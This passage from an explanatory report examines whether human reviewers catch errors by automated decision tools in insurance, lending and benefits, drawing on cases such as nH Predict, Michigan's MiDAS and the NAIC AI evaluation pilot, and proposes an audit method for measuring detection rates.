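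The Robinhood case shows the danger of leaving favourable decisions unreviewed, since few customers complain about an approval until they lose money. FINRA found the errors by comparing approvals with the firm's criteria. It didn't report what share of the bots' approvals were wrong, or how many wrong approvals the principals had stopped.

### Reviewers under pressure to agree

Other investigations found that people did look at each case, but their employer discouraged them from disagreeing with the software. The best-known example involves nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used it for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Medicare beneficiaries.

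In 2023 the health news site STAT reported, from internal documents and interviews with former staff, that naviHealth had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's prediction, and later within 1%. Suppose an employee has 50 patients whose predicted stays add up to 1,000 days. If the 1% target applies to the total, she can go over by only ten days. She has the authority to disagree with the tool, but if she does so for one patient who needs 12 extra days, she misses her target unless she sends another patient home early.

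UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that doctors decide on coverage using Medicare's criteria. Families of patients, some of whom had died, sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of their seven claims and kept two based on contract. Those two depend largely on whether UnitedHealth broke the promise in its plan documents that clinical staff or physicians would make the decisions. A complete victory for the families might therefore establish only that the people named in the documents didn't really decide, and leave unknown how many decisions were wrong.

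In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published a report on post-hospital care, using internal documents and data from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for this care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, as it handed more of the reviews to naviHealth and automated parts of them. UnitedHealth said the report misrepresented its practices.

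The subcommittee's staff described an internal test in which an automated tool helped UnitedHealthcare's reviewers finish cases faster and also led them to refuse more of them. The company said reviewers were finding evidence against approval that earlier reviewers had missed. If so, the tool was helping them catch wrong approvals. But the tool may instead have pointed reviewers towards reasons to refuse, and they followed it. The higher refusal rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. That would require rechecking the extra refusals, and the report doesn't include such a check.

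The subcommittee recommended that Medicare's regulator audit insurers whose denial rates jump and make sure that predictive tools don't unduly influence human reviewers. The audits are straightforward, but to check for undue influence, a regulator would need to know what the reviewers would have decided without the tool.

### Why successful appeals don't measure errors

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges an error rate of over 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reversed. The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, successful appeals show that about 0.18% of denials were wrong, but the error rate among the 99.8% that patients did not appeal cannot be determined from these figures.

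Better data come from prior authorisation requests in Medicare Advantage, and they show a similar pattern. KFF, a health policy research group, publishes figures on these requests, and the inspector general of the US health department reported earlier ones in 2018.

| Source | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2014–2016 | 1% | 75% | 0.75% |
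| KFF, 2023 | 11.7% | 81.7% | 9.6% |
| Allegation in the nH Predict lawsuit | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% |

In the KFF figures, patients or their doctors appeal 117 of every 1,000 denials and win about 96 of those appeals. The error rate is 9.6% if all the other denials were right, and about 98% if every denial that wasn't appealed was wrong. The actual rate is somewhere in between, and the 82% reversal rate is not a good basis for choosing a particular figure.

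People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, which would put the true error rate well below 82%. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. A reversal also isn't always proof of a mistake. The doctor may have sent a missing scan with the appeal, in which case both decisions were right given what the insurer had at the time. Or the insurer may have paid a small claim because arguing would have cost more.

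An insurer can also lower its reversal rate without helping most of the people it wrongly denies. According to the Senate report, a UnitedHealthcare working group met in December 2022 to explore using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which of those appeals would succeed. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 people, of whom 100 would appeal and win. If it could identify those 100 and approve them at the start, its reversal rate would fall to zero while 900 wrong denials remained. The report doesn't show that UnitedHealthcare did this, but the possibility is why a regulator shouldn't judge a review programme by how many appeals the insurer loses.

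### Reopening the files

The inspector general's office came much closer to measuring a real error rate in April 2022. It reviewed 250 refusals of prior authorisation and 250 refusals to pay for care patients had already received, all from one week in June 2019 at the 15 largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Coding experts examined the cases, and doctors read the medical records when the decision depended on clinical judgement.

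The inspectors found that 13% of the prior authorisation refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. Given the sample size, the true figure is likely to be within about four percentage points of that. They also found that 18% of the payment refusals were for claims that met both the coverage rules and the insurer's own billing rules. They traced most of these wrong payment refusals to mistakes by human reviewers, such as overlooking a document, and to systems that insurers had programmed wrongly or not updated.

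The inspectors weren't testing AI and didn't separate denials that software had recommended from the rest. They sampled only final denials, so their 13% error rate doesn't show how many errors reviewers had caught, and two insurers with very different reviewers could have the same rate. If a system recommends 1,000 denials, 130 of them wrong, and the reviewers uphold them all, the error rate among final denials is 13% and the detection rate is zero. If a worse system recommends 1,250 denials, 380 of them wrong, and the reviewers catch 250 of those errors, 130 of the remaining 1,000 denials are wrong. The error rate is again 13%, but the detection rate is 66%.

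Michigan's public unemployment insurance programme provides the nearest thing to a comparison with and without human review. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment insurance agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. After lawsuits and complaints, the state rechecked 62,784 accusations.

| Who made the accusation | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
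| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The share of errors that staff caught can't be worked out from these error rates, because the agency didn't assign cases at random. Out of every 100 accusations by the software alone, 85 were wrong and 15 right. If staff had started with that mix and dropped only wrong accusations, they would have had to drop 73 of the 85 to bring the error rate down to 44%. They would then have caught 86% of the errors, not about half, which is a better detection rate than in most of the experiments on document review. But staff may have handled cases where fraud was more likely from the start. If 44% of those accusations were wrong before anyone looked at them, staff caught none of the errors.

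The remaining errors matter more to the people accused. Public employees had some part in falsely accusing nearly 10,000 of them of fraud. MiDAS was also wrong so often that staff should have easily noticed a problem. Reviewers of a modern claims system that errs in 2% of cases would see far fewer signs of one.

### What credit investigations looked for

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, without admitting wrongdoing. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's AI underwriting models disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, partly through a variable based on the average default rate at the applicant's college. She also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and hadn't tested its models for unequal effects. The settlement requires Earnest to run these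 tests and report to the attorney general.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. This is another reason not to rely on agreement rates. If underwriters used to distrust applicants from certain colleges and the model learned to do the same, a reviewer who shares that distrust will agree with the model's refusals. The attorney general was concerned with effects on whole groups of applicants, and the settlement gives no figure for how many individual refusals were wrong or how many a reviewer had corrected.

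European data protection authorities have mostly acted on complaints from people who couldn't find out why a computer had refused them. In 2023 Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 after the bank automatically rejected a credit card application from a customer with a good credit score and a regular high income. When the customer asked why, the bank gave general information about its scoring and declined to explain the individual case. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similarly failing to explain why it had automatically rejected card applications from several customers with good credit.

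In both cases the decisions were automated, and the authority worked from the customers' complaints and the companies' answers. The authorities fined the companies for failing to explain the decisions. Neither authority set out to measure how often the systems wrongly refused people, though the Berlin customer's finances make a mistake look likely. An explanation helps expose errors, because a customer who learns that the bank recorded the wrong income can send a payslip. But it helps only people who ask, so complaints have much the same weakness as appeals.

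### Asking firms how they supervise AI

Some regulators examine how firms manage AI before anyone complains. *Beware the gap*, an October 2024 review by Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, covered 23 licensed firms in banking, credit, insurance and financial advice, and 624 uses of AI that affected consumers directly or indirectly. At most firms, AI generally helped people make decisions rather than replacing them. Only 12 firms had AI policies that dealt with fairness, and only ten had policies on telling consumers about AI. One firm relied on a supplier's credit risk model that it couldn't explain.

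ASIC was concerned that governance would fall behind as firms adopted AI faster. It relied on what the firms told it about their systems and policies and didn't recheck a sample of loans or claims, so it couldn't tell how many of the AI's errors people noticed.

The most extensive current effort of this kind is in US insurance. In March 2026, 12 states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the NAIC's AI Systems Evaluation Tool, the questionnaire whose scope insurers and regulators had debated in December 2025. The NAIC has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement to make its purpose clearer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that it is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. Examiners can use any of its four exhibits and change the questions. The table describes version 5.0, which the NAIC presented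 at the end of August.

| Exhibit | What the insurer reports | Questions about human review |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number and uses of AI systems and models in each part of the business | None, but the count of models affecting consumers includes those that only advise a person |
| B | Governance of AI, as a narrative or a checklist | In the narrative, whether a person is in the loop and how the insurer finds and resolves errors |
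| C | Details of each high-risk model, including its limits, testing and past regulatory action | Whether the model automates, augments or supports a decision |
| D | Which of about two dozen kinds of data the models use | None |

The narrative question in Exhibit B is the most useful one for judging review. It also covers whether the insurer handles high volumes and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. An examiner can combine these answers. If an insurer has cut its claims handlers from 100 to 60 while the number of claims stayed the same, each file gets 40% less human time on average, and the examiner can reasonably ask what the handlers have stopped doing.

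But the checklist version has no equivalent question, and an insurer can truthfully answer the narrative version's question by saying that a handler confirms every denial. None of the four exhibits has a field for the share of recommendations that handlers override or the share of errors they catch. The NAIC did not add the wording about a person in the loop until version 5.0, five months into the pilot.

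Version 5.0 does close one loophole. Examiners want insurers to rate the risk of their AI systems before taking any controls into account. If a system recommends denials and a handler checks them, the insurer therefore shouldn't be able to use those checks to justify a low risk rating.

Another gap is that tools which only supply information count as "support" and arguably fall outside even the NAIC's broad test of direct consumer impact. The AI summary that leaves out the burst pipe would probably be one of these. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the regulators in August that insurers commonly use AI to summarise claims for adjusters. He included these summaries among the uses that need meaningful review, in which the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to question the result.

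In a July 2026 letter, the ACLI, which represents life insurers, asked the NAIC to drop Exhibit D and to exclude from its questions generalised linear models, the standard statistical formulas that insurers have long used to set prices. It argued that regulators already understand these models and review them in other ways. It also wanted "consumer impact" to include an insurer's decision only if it "directly and adversely affects a consumer". Under that wording, examiners would learn less about systems that wrongly pay claims or set premiums too low. Version 5.0 keeps Exhibit D and counts generalised linear models in a separate column, so examiners can decide whether to ask more about them.

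### What the pilot has made public

Regulators have said much more about how the pilot ran than about what they found, on which they have said very little. Some states added the questions to examinations they had already planned, and others sent them as a separate questionnaire. By June, according to the NAIC, some states were reviewing answers to the first two exhibits and at least one had reached Exhibit C, while others were still waiting for their examinations to begin. States and insurers wanted clearer definitions, particularly of when a system's effects are large enough to matter. Nicole Crockett, from Florida's regulator, said the pilot had worked well because the states collaborated closely.

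This is useful for designing a questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. The states will also keep insurers' answers confidential, so the public may never see what insurers said about human review.

Imsirovic's account is the best public indication. When he asks insurers how they govern AI, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop. His evidence comes mostly from conversations, and he told the regulators he hadn't seen a great deal of documentation. An insurance lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot* complained that people treat a human in the loop "like a cure", even though reviewers tend to become complacent.

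Imsirovic suggested that an insurer should be able to show an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. Such an example is better evidence than a policy document, but an insurer that handles 10,000 claims could find one even if its reviewers missed almost every error. His advice on monitoring is more demanding. He would check whether the insurer changed a threshold, limited a model's use or added human review when results got worse, and he regards a dashboard that never leads to a change as weak evidence.

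Examiners may not yet have much to review when it comes to AI agents. At a meeting in June, the Nevada regulator Gennady Stolyarov asked whether insurers had built test environments in which an agent's actions change nothing permanently until a person accepts the result. Michael David Ruiz of the consulting firm Deloitte said he hadn't yet seen this working smoothly all the way from testing to live use. Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, said that when several departments and suppliers each run part of a process, a customer may not be able to reach anyone who understands enough of it to correct a mistake.

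The NAIC planned to revise the text twice more, after public comments, and to consider adopting version 7.0 at its national meeting in November 2026. The exhibits are optional for examiners, so adoption alone wouldn't require any insurer to answer them.

### What an audit would have to record

An outside auditor could estimate a detection rate from a firm's ordinary records, without planting any errors. The auditor would need to recheck final refusals, as the inspector general's office did using experts, and also the cases where reviewers overruled the system.

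Suppose an insurer's system recommended 20,000 denials last year, and handlers upheld 19,000 and reversed 1,000. The auditor picks files at random from each group and has experts decide them from scratch.

| What the handler did | Files | Rechecked | AI was wrong in the sample | Estimated AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld the denial | 19,000 | 400 | 20 | 950 |
| Reversed the denial | 1,000 | 200 | 150 | 750 |

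The system made about 1,700 errors, and the handlers corrected 750 of them, a detection rate of about 44%. The other 250 reversals overturned correct recommendations, about 1.4% of the 18,300 the system made. Review therefore reduced the number of wrong decisions from about 1,700 to 1,200. Because the estimate rests on 20 errors found in 400 files, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 58%. Even at 58%, the handlers would miss 42% of the errors. A sample of the same size from the payments would show what the system gets wrong in customers' favour.

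For this to work, the firm would have to keep several things that most of the rules on review don't require, and the auditor would have to add some of their own:

- the system's recommendation as it stood before the handler opened the file, with the version of the model that produced it
- the documents and summaries the handler could see at the time, and which of them she opened
- the handler's decision, her reason for any change, and whether a manager later reversed it
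- recommendations that went out without review, so that the sample isn't limited to the queue
- the expert's decision, made without knowing what the system or the handler had decided
- any evidence that arrived later, kept apart so that it doesn't turn a reasonable decision into an error
- the kind of error and what it cost the customer or the firm

The experts will sometimes disagree, especially about amounts, so two of them should decide each file separately and the auditor should publish how often they agree. If each expert takes an hour per file, the 600 files take 1,200 hours. At $100 an hour, the review costs $120,000, less than any of the fines described above.
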